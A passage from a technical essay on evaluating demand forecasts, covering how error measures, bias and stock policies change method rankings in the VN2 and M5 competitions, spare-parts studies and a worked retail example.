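A second test comes from VN2, a competition that Nicolas Vandeput ran in 2025 after VN1. Participants submitted orders instead of forecasts. According to *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, the winner's report, they ordered once a week for six weeks for 599 grocery series. Each order arrived in time for the third week after it, and the simulation ran for eight weeks. Leftover stock never spoiled, and unmet demand did not carry over. A lost sale cost €1 and a unit left at the end of a week cost €0.20, so the newsvendor percentile was 1/1.2 ≈ 83%.

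The winner, Bartosz Szabłowski, used gradient-boosted trees for the forecasts and a simple formula for the stock target:

$$\text{target} = \hat{y} + 0.967\,\phi\,\sqrt{\hat{y}} .$$

0.967 is the normal quantile for 83%. Szabłowski chose the constant $\phi$ to minimise total cost on past weeks. If $\phi$ were 1, a forecast of 9 units would give a target of about 12. The total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the €4,334 of the organisers' benchmark, a seasonally weighted 13-week average with enough stock for four weeks.

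Szabłowski built the winning forecasts with ordinary accuracy measures, training the trees on squared errors of scaled sales and choosing their settings by MAE in units. Costs entered only in the ordering formula. This counts against the idea that a company has to fit its forecasts to costs, though we can't tell from the result how much of the saving came from the forecasts and how much from the formula. The scoring was also simpler than in a real shop because every product had the same unit costs, so losing the sale of a bottle of champagne cost the same as losing the sale of a carton of milk.

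### Spare parts under a service contract

Chin and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and service at the spare-parts supplier that is judged on complete orders. Its demand is much sparser than a supermarket's, with no requests in 70% of months. They compared 38 methods, from moving averages to pretrained models, by replaying 20,330 real orders. Each method's forecasts set a stock target for every part:

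$$S = \hat{\mu}\,(L+R) + z\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{L+R} .$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the monthly forecast, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the method's own estimate of the uncertainty, $L$ is the six-month delivery time, $R$ is the one month between reviews, and $z$ is a safety factor, which was the same for all methods.

The more accurate methods tended to give worse service, measured by the share of complete orders (rank correlation −0.555, 95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26). The accuracy score below is each method's absolute error over six months divided by that of a three-month average, so lower is better.

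| Method | Scaled error | Complete orders | Stock relative to the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small), a pretrained model | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| Naive forecast | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |

Chin and colleagues trace much of the reversal to bias. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's forecasts for a year were 8.9 units too high on average, while those of TimesFM, another pretrained model, were 8.3 units too low. The formula multiplies the monthly forecast by seven, so a forecast one unit a month too high adds seven units to the stock target. More than half of Croston's absolute error came from months with no demand. MAE penalises those forecasts, but they meant parts were in stock for the months when customers did order.

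Another experiment isolates the effect by multiplying the TimesFM forecasts by a constant. It measures service as the share of months with demand in which stock met that demand in full.

| Multiplier | Scaled error | Months fully served |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.859 | 58.5% |
| 1 | 0.945 | 63.6% |
| 1.39 (almost no bias) | not reported | 67.7% |

Lowering every forecast by a quarter made the model more accurate but worsened service. Removing the bias improved service but required 76% more stock.

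The same diagnosis led to a correction for Chronos-2, a newer pretrained model. Before forecasting, Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of each series and divides by its standard deviation, then reverses both steps. For a part with few requests, the many zeros pull that mean down. The typical part averaged 0.47 units over all months but 2.10 in the months with demand. Chin and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation from only the months with demand, without retraining the model.

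| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled error, pooled over parts | **0.831** | 0.948 |
| Average forecast for six months | 2.52 units too low | 0.10 units too low |
| Months fully served, at a 90% target | 77.5% | **92.0%** |
| Complete orders | 54% | **63%** |

The correction made the forecasts less accurate but more useful. Even so, their share of complete orders, 63%, only matched that of the naive forecast and was well short of Chin and colleagues' 80% target.

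These results do not prove that Croston's method is cheaper, because it required 42% more stock than the naive forecast and the study does not combine the costs of stock and lost orders into a single total. The amount of stock also does not fully explain the difference in completed orders. The weighted moving average led to nearly as much stock as the naive forecast, but fewer orders were completed.

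### Why the studies disagree

Chin and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and service for individual parts, which was −0.58 for the contract parts, −0.17 for a sample of the air-force parts and +0.36 for monthly M5 sales. Only about 5% of the monthly figures in the M5 test year were zeros, so there were few months without sales in which upward-biased forecasts could build up spare stock. However, sparse demand does not fully explain the differences. The air-force parts have the most zeros, yet their correlation is weak, and contract parts chosen to match them still had correlations of −0.42 to −0.47.

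The stock policy matters at least as much. If all methods share one safety factor, a method that forecasts too much holds more stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method its own cost-optimal factor, the correlation for complete orders shrank from −0.555 to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. A company that tunes its safety stock to its forecasting method can therefore expect a much weaker conflict between accuracy and service than with a shared factor. Some conflict may remain, since even with the largest factor tested, the weighted moving average and TimesFM completed at most 63% of orders, compared with 97% or more for the methods that forecast too much.

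The contract makes shortages more expensive, so the company should aim for a high percentile of demand, and an upward bias moves its stock in that direction. The same bias helps less in a shop where customers who can't find one item still buy the rest. In an even milder case, Petropoulos and colleagues ran 334 of the M3 competition's monthly industry series through an order-up-to policy and found that combinations of methods, which are usually accurate, also had the best inventory results.

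### Separating the forecast from the ordering rule

A cost measure scores a forecast and an ordering rule together. In the newsvendor example, a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities but reports the median costs the shop €9.20 a week, while one who forecasts 3 every week without looking at the data costs it €8.80. The shop would be wrong to dismiss the first forecaster, who only needs to report the 67th percentile instead of the median.

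The purchasing rule can also affect inventory costs more than the forecast does. In simulations on M5 data, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that better forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but that improving the stock policy could save even more. A company that changes both at once cannot tell which produced the saving. Lokad advises running the same purchasing rule with each forecast. However, the spare-parts study shows that a shared rule can favor forecasts with one kind of bias, so the company should repeat the test with the rule tuned separately to each method, using data from before the test.

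Forecasting and ordering can also be merged into one step, with mixed results. In *Integrating Forecasting and Inventory Decisions Using Machine Learning*, Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute trained models for three Belgian food companies to predict the best order directly. This cut costs substantially on smooth series but raised them on erratic and lumpy ones, where a cost-based method would be most useful.

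Many companies also do not know their costs. Their accounts include purchase prices and storage, but not the future business they lose when customers go elsewhere after a shortage and do not come back. In the newsvendor example, the best order is 3 units if the shop loses only its margin. If it also loses more than €4 of future business with each missing unit, the best order rises to 12. Sales records do not include unmet demand either. Lokad gives the example of a shop that sells its last winter coat in November. Its season forecast of 100 coats matched its sales exactly, but nobody knows how many more it could have sold.

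Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, replace the missing cost figures with a service target, such as meeting demand in full in 95% of order cycles. For 229 products from a British maker of cleaning and hygiene goods, they simulated the company's stock and chose the exponential smoothing constant that came closest to the target. Over the following year, this gave better inventory results than conventional fitting, although the forecasts were less accurate. The target still implies a judgement about costs, because in the newsvendor setting 95% is the best level only if being one unit short costs 19 times as much as having one unit left over.

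A company needs less information to choose between two forecasting methods than to decide how much to order. It can calculate the cost ratio at which the methods tie, such as the 3.5 for the two neural networks above. It then only has to judge whether its own shortages cost more or less than that ratio implies. A buyer can often do this without an exact figure.

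## What the choice of measure does to comparisons of methods

Researchers rarely know what a company's shortages cost, so most studies compare forecasting methods by MAE, RMSE or scaled versions of them. When a study reports several measures for the same forecasts, readers can check how much its conclusion depends on the measure.

### Spare parts: the lowest MAE and the second-highest RMSSE

Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, tested seven methods on the 5,000 RAF spare parts. Two were gradient-boosted trees, CatBoost and XGBoost. The others were SBA, TSB, ETS (exponential smoothing with automatic model selection), ADIDA and IMAPA. The last two combine months into longer blocks before forecasting so that fewer figures are zero.

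| | MAE, 3 months | RMSSE, 3 months | MAE, 12 months | RMSSE, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | **2.315** | 0.710 | **1.930** | 0.704 |
| TSB | 2.379 | **0.456** | 2.283 | 0.624 |
| IMAPA | 2.400 | 0.462 | 2.285 | 0.604 |
| ADIDA | 2.419 | 0.466 | 2.305 | **0.601** |
| XGBoost | 2.557 | 0.952 | 2.533 | 1.268 |
| ETS | 2.573 | 0.482 | 2.461 | 0.617 |
| SBA | 2.767 | 0.512 | 2.666 | 0.626 |

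CatBoost has the lowest MAE over 3 and 12 months, but the second-highest RMSSE, after XGBoost. Over 6 months, CatBoost and TSB nearly tie on MAE, at 2.261 and 2.260, and CatBoost again has the second-highest RMSSE.

Kislinskii and Hameed explain that CatBoost usually had small errors but occasionally very large ones. Alternatively, CatBoost may have forecast the median, which is zero for most of these parts, while the other methods forecast the mean. Their paper does not state CatBoost's training loss, but by default the program minimises squared errors, which would lead it to forecast the mean too.

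The scores are also evidence against the alternative. Suppose a part has a 1/12 chance of being requested each month, always in the same quantity. In a three-month test, the RMSSE averaged over many such parts is about 0.35 for a forecast of zero, which is the median, and 0.49 for the true mean. The zero forecast does better because taking a root for each part favours it in short tests. Over 12 months the figures are 0.58 and 0.62. The five statistical methods score close to these figures, but CatBoost's scores are well above both. Forecasting the median would have lowered CatBoost's RMSSE, so its large errors must have another cause.

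One possible cause is that parts with large requests dominate the MAE but not the RMSSE. If CatBoost was trained on all the parts at once, with demand measured in pieces, it may have forecast the parts with large requests well and the rest poorly. Cutting the error by 20 pieces on one part offsets adding half a piece to the error on each of 40 others. But if those 40 parts normally get one request a year, for a single piece, forecasting half a piece too many each month gives each of them an RMSSE of about 1.3. This explanation would fit both columns of results, and Kislinskii and Hameed could test it by publishing separate scores for parts with large and small requests.

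They also rounded all forecasts to whole pieces, because nobody can order a fraction of a part. CatBoost kept its place on both measures over 3 and 12 months. But IMAPA replaced TSB as the method with the lowest three-month RMSSE, and SBA's fell by 15%, from 0.512 to 0.434. Rounding a correct forecast of the mean should raise the squared error. It lowered the error here probably because it turned many small forecasts into zeros, and most parts had no requests in three months. Over 12 months, rounding lowered SBA's RMSSE by only 5%.

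The same effect casts doubt on the paper's main result, that combining IMAPA with CatBoost improves accuracy by up to 10%. IMAPA predicts the size of the demand, and CatBoost predicts whether there will be any. Compared with IMAPA alone, the combination lowered MAE by 25%, 19% and 19% over 3, 6 and 12 months, and RMSSE by 10%, 3% and 1%. Merely setting more forecasts to zero would produce a similar pattern, with a large reduction in MAE and a reduction in RMSSE that shrinks as the test gets longer. Publishing the bias would show whether this happened.

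### A simulation in which one model changes places

A researcher who simulates sales knows the true distribution and can see why a ranking changes. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 series from nine known processes to test TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that Google released in August 2026. The series were new, so the model could not have seen them in training. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, its average MASE was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. Every general-purpose classical method had an average MASE at least 2.2 times that of the best method in at least one combination.

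One of the nine processes is intermittent, with a 30% chance of a sale in each period and an average sale of five units, so mean sales are 1.5 units per period and the median is zero. In theory, forecasting the true mean gives an MAE 40% higher and an RMSE 14% lower than forecasting zero. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 12 periods ahead from histories of 24 to 200 periods. The ranges below cover these history lengths, and a positive bias means the forecast was too low.

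| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias, scaled like MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero forecast | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Mean of past sales | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| SBA | 0.92 to 1.03 | 0.69 to 0.76 | −0.05 to 0.04 |

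TimesFM-3's point forecast is the median, which had a lower MASE than six specialised methods for intermittent demand, including Croston's, at every length. But the zero forecast had an even lower MASE, and the specialised methods had a lower RMSSE. TimesFM-3 also gives nine deciles, the levels that sales are predicted to stay below with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of these deciles as the point forecast, TimesFM-3 no longer had a lower MASE than all the specialised methods, but it matched the best methods on RMSSE.

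Neither result shows that the model extracted more information from the series than a simple average did. Ebrahim and colleagues compared whole predictive distributions by averaging the pinball loss over all nine deciles. TimesFM-3 scored 0.288 to 0.325, and the deciles of past sales scored slightly better, at 0.282 to 0.314. Four other pretrained models gave similar results. However, the test favoured simple methods because sales in one period did not depend on earlier ones. A real series with streaks, seasons or promotions would give a large model more to learn.

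### When the measure makes little difference

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues (2022) examined whether the ranking of forecasting methods changes significantly with the measure. In a large empirical study, they found only small differences in average ranks, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors.

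This does not contradict the results for spare parts if most of the spare-parts series had few periods without sales. That seems likely, because those results included percentage errors, which are undefined when sales are zero.

The simulation suggests why smoother series would give this result. For seven of the nine processes, replacing TimesFM-3's median with the mean of its deciles changed the average MASE by at most 0.01. The exceptions were the intermittent process and one with a sudden jump in level. On roughly symmetric series, a method that predicts the mean well also predicts the median well. The finding of Koutsandreas and colleagues is therefore reassuring for a company that forecasts monthly totals for whole product groups, but much less so for one that forecasts daily sales of single products.

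### Medians compared with means

Many recent comparisons score a model that reports medians against methods that forecast means, without having each report the statistic that the measure rewards. *FARE* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a method that corrects a model's forecasts by looking up similar past weeks, and tests it on four retail datasets by MAE and WAPE. The main starting point was the median forecast of the pretrained model Chronos-2.

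On the Walmart data from the M5 competition, where an average of 62% of the days in each product's recent history had no sales, they found:

| Method | WAPE |
|---|---|
| FARE, correcting Chronos-2 | 64.1% |
| Chronos-2, median | 68.3% |
| XGBoost | 73.3% |
| Ridge regression | 75.0% |
| ETS | 75.5% |
| SARIMA, a classical seasonal model | 77.9% |

Ridge regression minimises squared errors and so forecasts the mean, as do ETS and SARIMA. WAPE favours forecasts of the median, which puts all three at a disadvantage. XGBoost is at the same disadvantage if Gu and colleagues left its default loss unchanged.

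The different targets could account for most of the lead of Chronos-2 over XGBoost, ridge regression and ETS. The reported scores imply average sales of about 1.3 units a day. If sales follow a Poisson distribution with that mean, forecasting the median gives a WAPE of 65% and forecasting the mean gives 71%, which is 9% higher. In the table, WAPE is 7% higher for XGBoost than for Chronos-2, and 10% higher for ridge regression and ETS. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the products' sales rates differ widely.

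The other three datasets have much higher sales per series, so the mean and the median should be closer together. XGBoost's WAPE was 3% higher than Chronos-2's on one of these datasets, 2% higher on another, and 25% lower on the third. This fits the suspicion about the Walmart data, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

FARE's 6% improvement over Chronos-2 is more convincing. Gu and colleagues fitted FARE with a smoothed version of the absolute error, so both forecasts estimate the median.

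### Asking each model for the right number

An evaluator can make such comparisons fair by choosing the measure first and then taking the matching number from each model:

| What the model produces | Number to score by MAE or WAPE | Number to score by RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Many simulated sales figures | Their median | Their mean |
| Quantiles | The 50% quantile | The average of many evenly spaced quantiles |
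| One number, trained on squared error | Retrain with absolute error | The number as it is |
| One number, trained on absolute error | The number as it is | Retrain with squared error |
| An average rate, as in Croston's method | The median of a count distribution with that mean | The rate as it is |

Some of these conversions can fail. ETS usually assumes normally distributed errors, and the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so using the median gives the same forecast and leaves ETS at the same disadvantage. The evaluator needs to use a distribution suited to counts or estimate the median from the model's past errors.

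Averaging the nine deciles can give a forecast far below the mean, because it leaves out sales above the 90% quantile. For the product that sells 1, 2, 3 or 12 units with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%, the deciles are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 12. Their average is 3.1, while the true mean is 4. If a product sells in fewer than 10% of periods, all nine correct deciles are zero, and so is their average. In the simulation the method worked well because sales occurred in 30% of periods. For the RAF parts, which have demand in about one month in twelve, an evaluator would need either simulated sales or quantiles well above 90%.

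When a model allows none of these conversions, the evaluator can report which number the model forecasts and include the zero forecast in the table. If the zero forecast has the lowest MAE, a model's lower MAE than other models is little evidence that it forecasts better.

### Units, revenue and profit at one retailer

Measuring error in money instead of units can also change which method scores best. Hobor and colleagues forecast a year of daily sales of hygiene products and scored the results with several measures. They trained each model either on one product group at a time or on the whole category, and also tried using an imputation model to fill gaps in the data. In the table, "demand error" is the price-weighted measure that Zalando uses, and the lowest value in each column is in bold.

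| Model | MAE | RMSE | Demand error | Revenue error by product | Profit error by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, by group | 0.605 | **1.440** | 0.670 | 23.1% | 11.7% |
| XGBoost, by group | **0.597** | 1.441 | 0.670 | **21.5%** | 9.6% |
| LightGBM, whole category | 0.626 | 1.468 | **0.665** | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| XGBoost, whole category | 0.628 | 1.488 | 0.675 | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| N-BEATS, a neural network, by group with gaps filled | 0.789 | 2.077 | 0.963 | 42.2% | **4.0%** |

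The four tree models are so close that another year could easily change their order. Any of them would be a reasonable choice under the first four measures.

The neural network's profit error was only 4% by product group and store zone, but Hobor and colleagues added up the profits of all products in each group and zone before measuring it, so misses on different products could offset each other. For single products, the network's profit error was 40%. Its revenue error by group was 21%, and its forecasts were also 21% too low in total value. To miss that much revenue but so little profit, the forecasts must have been too high for some products with good margins and too low for others with poor ones. Those errors happened to offset each other, so the low profit error is a poor reason for a manager to choose the network.

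### The M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 was the largest test of such methods on retail data. According to Makridakis and colleagues, 5,507 teams took part. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks used exponential smoothing for each product in each store and added up those forecasts to get totals. It was beaten by 415 teams, or 7.5%. Of these, 249 beat it by more than 5%, 106 by more than 10%, 42 by more than 15% and five by more than 20%. The winner beat it by 22.4%.

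These percentages refer to the revenue-weighted score over all twelve levels of aggregation. The average gain of the top 50 teams was very different from level to level:

| Level | Average gain over the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Total sales | 40% |
| Departments, and categories or departments by state | about 23% |
| Single products, for the whole chain, by state or by store | 3% |

The gain for a store that orders single products was therefore much smaller than the headline figure. The teams that forecast single products best were also not the best overall. Among the top 50, the overall winner came 11th for products by store, and the runner-up, Matthias Anderer, came 48th.

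The order changed again when Makridakis and colleagues dropped the revenue weights and ranked the 50 teams separately on each of the 42,840 series. The team that had finished eighth now had the best average rank. Of the five prize winners, only the third-placed team did about as well.

Kolassa counted the series on which the leading entries had a lower MSE than the benchmark. The winner did on 58.5% of them, but the runner-up did on only 6.7%. Kolassa thinks this is partly because the runner-up submitted whole numbers. Rounding turns many forecasts for slow sellers into zeros, which raises their squared error. The benchmark beat all five prize winners on 19.3% of the series.

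None of the five winners trained their models on plain absolute error. The first and fourth used LightGBM with a Tweedie loss, the third used neural networks with a modified Tweedie loss, and the fifth used LightGBM with a Poisson loss. The Tweedie distribution allows for many exact zeros together with a long tail of positive values. For a forecast $x$ and true mean $\mu$, the slope of the expected loss is proportional to

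$$x^{-\rho}\,(x-\mu) ,$$

where $\rho$ is 0 for squared error, 1 for the Poisson loss and between 1 and 2 for the Tweedie losses used for such data. The slope is zero at $x = \mu$ in every case, so all these losses aim at the mean, as the competition's score did. They differ in the factor $x^{-\rho}$, which reduces the influence of fast sellers when one model learns from thousands of products in units. A forecaster can therefore target the mean without letting the largest series dominate the training.

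The runner-up used a custom asymmetric loss, and minimizing such a loss does not generally produce forecasts of the mean. He then multiplied the product forecasts by factors that made their totals match separate forecasts for the higher levels. This helps explain why he ranked second overall but near the bottom of the top 50 for single products.

### How stable the M5 ranking was

A ranking is useful to a company only if it would be similar for other products and other months. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this with the top 50 entries. They split the products at random into two halves 76 times, each time ranking the entries on both halves and calculating the rank correlation between the two rankings. In another test they compared the rankings for the first 14 days of the test month with those for the last 14.

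| Measure | Halves of the products, all levels | Two fortnights, all levels | Two fortnights, products by store only |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 score, with revenue weights | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.74 |
| RMSSE | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| MASE | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| MAE | 0.64 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| WAPE | 0.88 | −0.07 | 0.40 |

For the top five entries, the correlation between the two halves under the M5 score was only 0.29. A ranking based on all products would be somewhat more stable, because each half contains only half the data. But the comparison between fortnights used every product, and the ranking for all levels combined was still close to random under every measure. The single series for total sales gives each method only 14 daily forecast errors in a fortnight, which is too few to separate 50 good methods.

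For single products by store, the rankings were much steadier. The correlation between random halves was 0.93 under the M5 score and 0.99 under RMSSE without revenue weights. Equal weights for all 42,840 series gave correlations of at least 0.96 for every scaled or percentage measure in the study, because single products then make up almost the whole average. Hewamalage and colleagues also sought a compromise between the product–store series and the total. Giving the total about 5% of the weight kept most of the stability, while still counting the total as much as 1,500 average product–store series.

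A further experiment multiplied each method's forecasts by the constant that gave it the lowest error. For total sales under the M5 score, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.62, so a small upward or downward adjustment could have decided many methods' places. For sales of each product in each store, the correlation was 0.98.

Stability alone does not make a measure suitable. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking models alphabetically would be perfectly stable. The symmetric percentage error was among the most stable measures in their tests, yet for forecasts of each product in each store, all 50 entries would have scored better on it by forecasting no sales.

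The overall M5 score was also unstable across Ma and Fildes's five test periods. One LightGBM model, similar in design to the winning entries, scored 0.510 in the official test month, better than the winner's 0.520, but 0.652 the month before. Another model, which forecast 70 department totals and divided them among the products, came first or second in all five periods. It averaged 0.563, against 0.608 for the first model.

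The team that finished fourth had scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in its own earlier tests and did not expect a prize. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend using several test periods. The broader conclusion that tree models trained on many products forecast retail sales well is safer, because the three LightGBM models took the first three places in all five periods for forecasts of each product at each store.

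### A worked comparison

Suppose a chain sells 900 cheap products at €5 and 100 expensive ones at €50. In an average week it sells 0.5 units of each cheap product and 4 of each expensive one, with independent Poisson sales. It has 13 weeks of test data to help it decide whether to replace its current forecasting method with a pretrained model.

The chain adds up the weekly forecasts to plan a quarter's purchases. It therefore needs forecasts of the mean, because means add up, and so it chooses RMSE. To avoid a bias towards zero in a short test, it averages all the squared errors before taking the root. It writes down the decision, the target and the measure before looking at any scores.

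Each model's output should match the target. The pretrained model reports medians by default. Its distribution for the cheap products is exactly right, but it forecasts the median of 0 units rather than the mean of 0.5. For the expensive products, its mean of 3.2 is too low, and its median is 3. The current method already forecasts means. Its forecast of 0.8 for the cheap products is too high, but its forecast for the expensive ones is exactly right.

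**Report bias, and show units and money.** The chain scores the pretrained model both ways to see what difference the output makes. For the money score it multiplies each squared error by the product's fixed price, then divides by the sum of the prices so that the result stays in units. The expected results are:

| | Pretrained model, medians | Pretrained model, means | Current method |
|---|---|---|---|
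| MAE | **0.62** | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMSE | 1.084 | **0.956** | 0.965 |
| Price-weighted RMSE | 1.73 | 1.64 | **1.54** |
| Forecast of total units | 65% too low | 9% too low | 32% too high |
| Forecast of sales value | 33% too low | 18% too low | 6% too high |

With its default output, the pretrained model has the lowest MAE, but it would lead the chain to buy only about a third of the units it sells. When the model forecasts means instead, its RMSE is slightly lower than the current method's. The current method does better on the price-weighted score because it forecasts the expensive products accurately. The two bias rows show the same split.

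The chain resamples its 1,000 products by drawing 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the scores for each sample and repeats this a few thousand times. If the test results match the expected values above, the pretrained model has the lower RMSE in units in about 93% of the samples, while the current method has the lower price-weighted RMSE in practically all of them. The result in money is therefore much more certain than the result in units.

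Resampling also reveals a lead that depends on a single product. The probability that a given product is missing from a sample is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx 37\% ,$$

so if one product decides the comparison, the winner changes in at least about 37% of the samples. Resampling products does not show whether the quarter itself was unusual, because a holiday or a cold spring affects every sample. For that the chain needs other test periods, as the M5 results showed.

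If the chain has to use one method for everything and its purchasing budget is in euros, it should keep its current method. If it can use both, it should take the pretrained model's means for the cheap products and the current method for the expensive ones. This lowers the RMSE to 0.92 and the price-weighted RMSE to 1.53, better than either method alone. But the chain would have chosen this combination after seeing the results, so it should test the combination on another quarter before relying on it.
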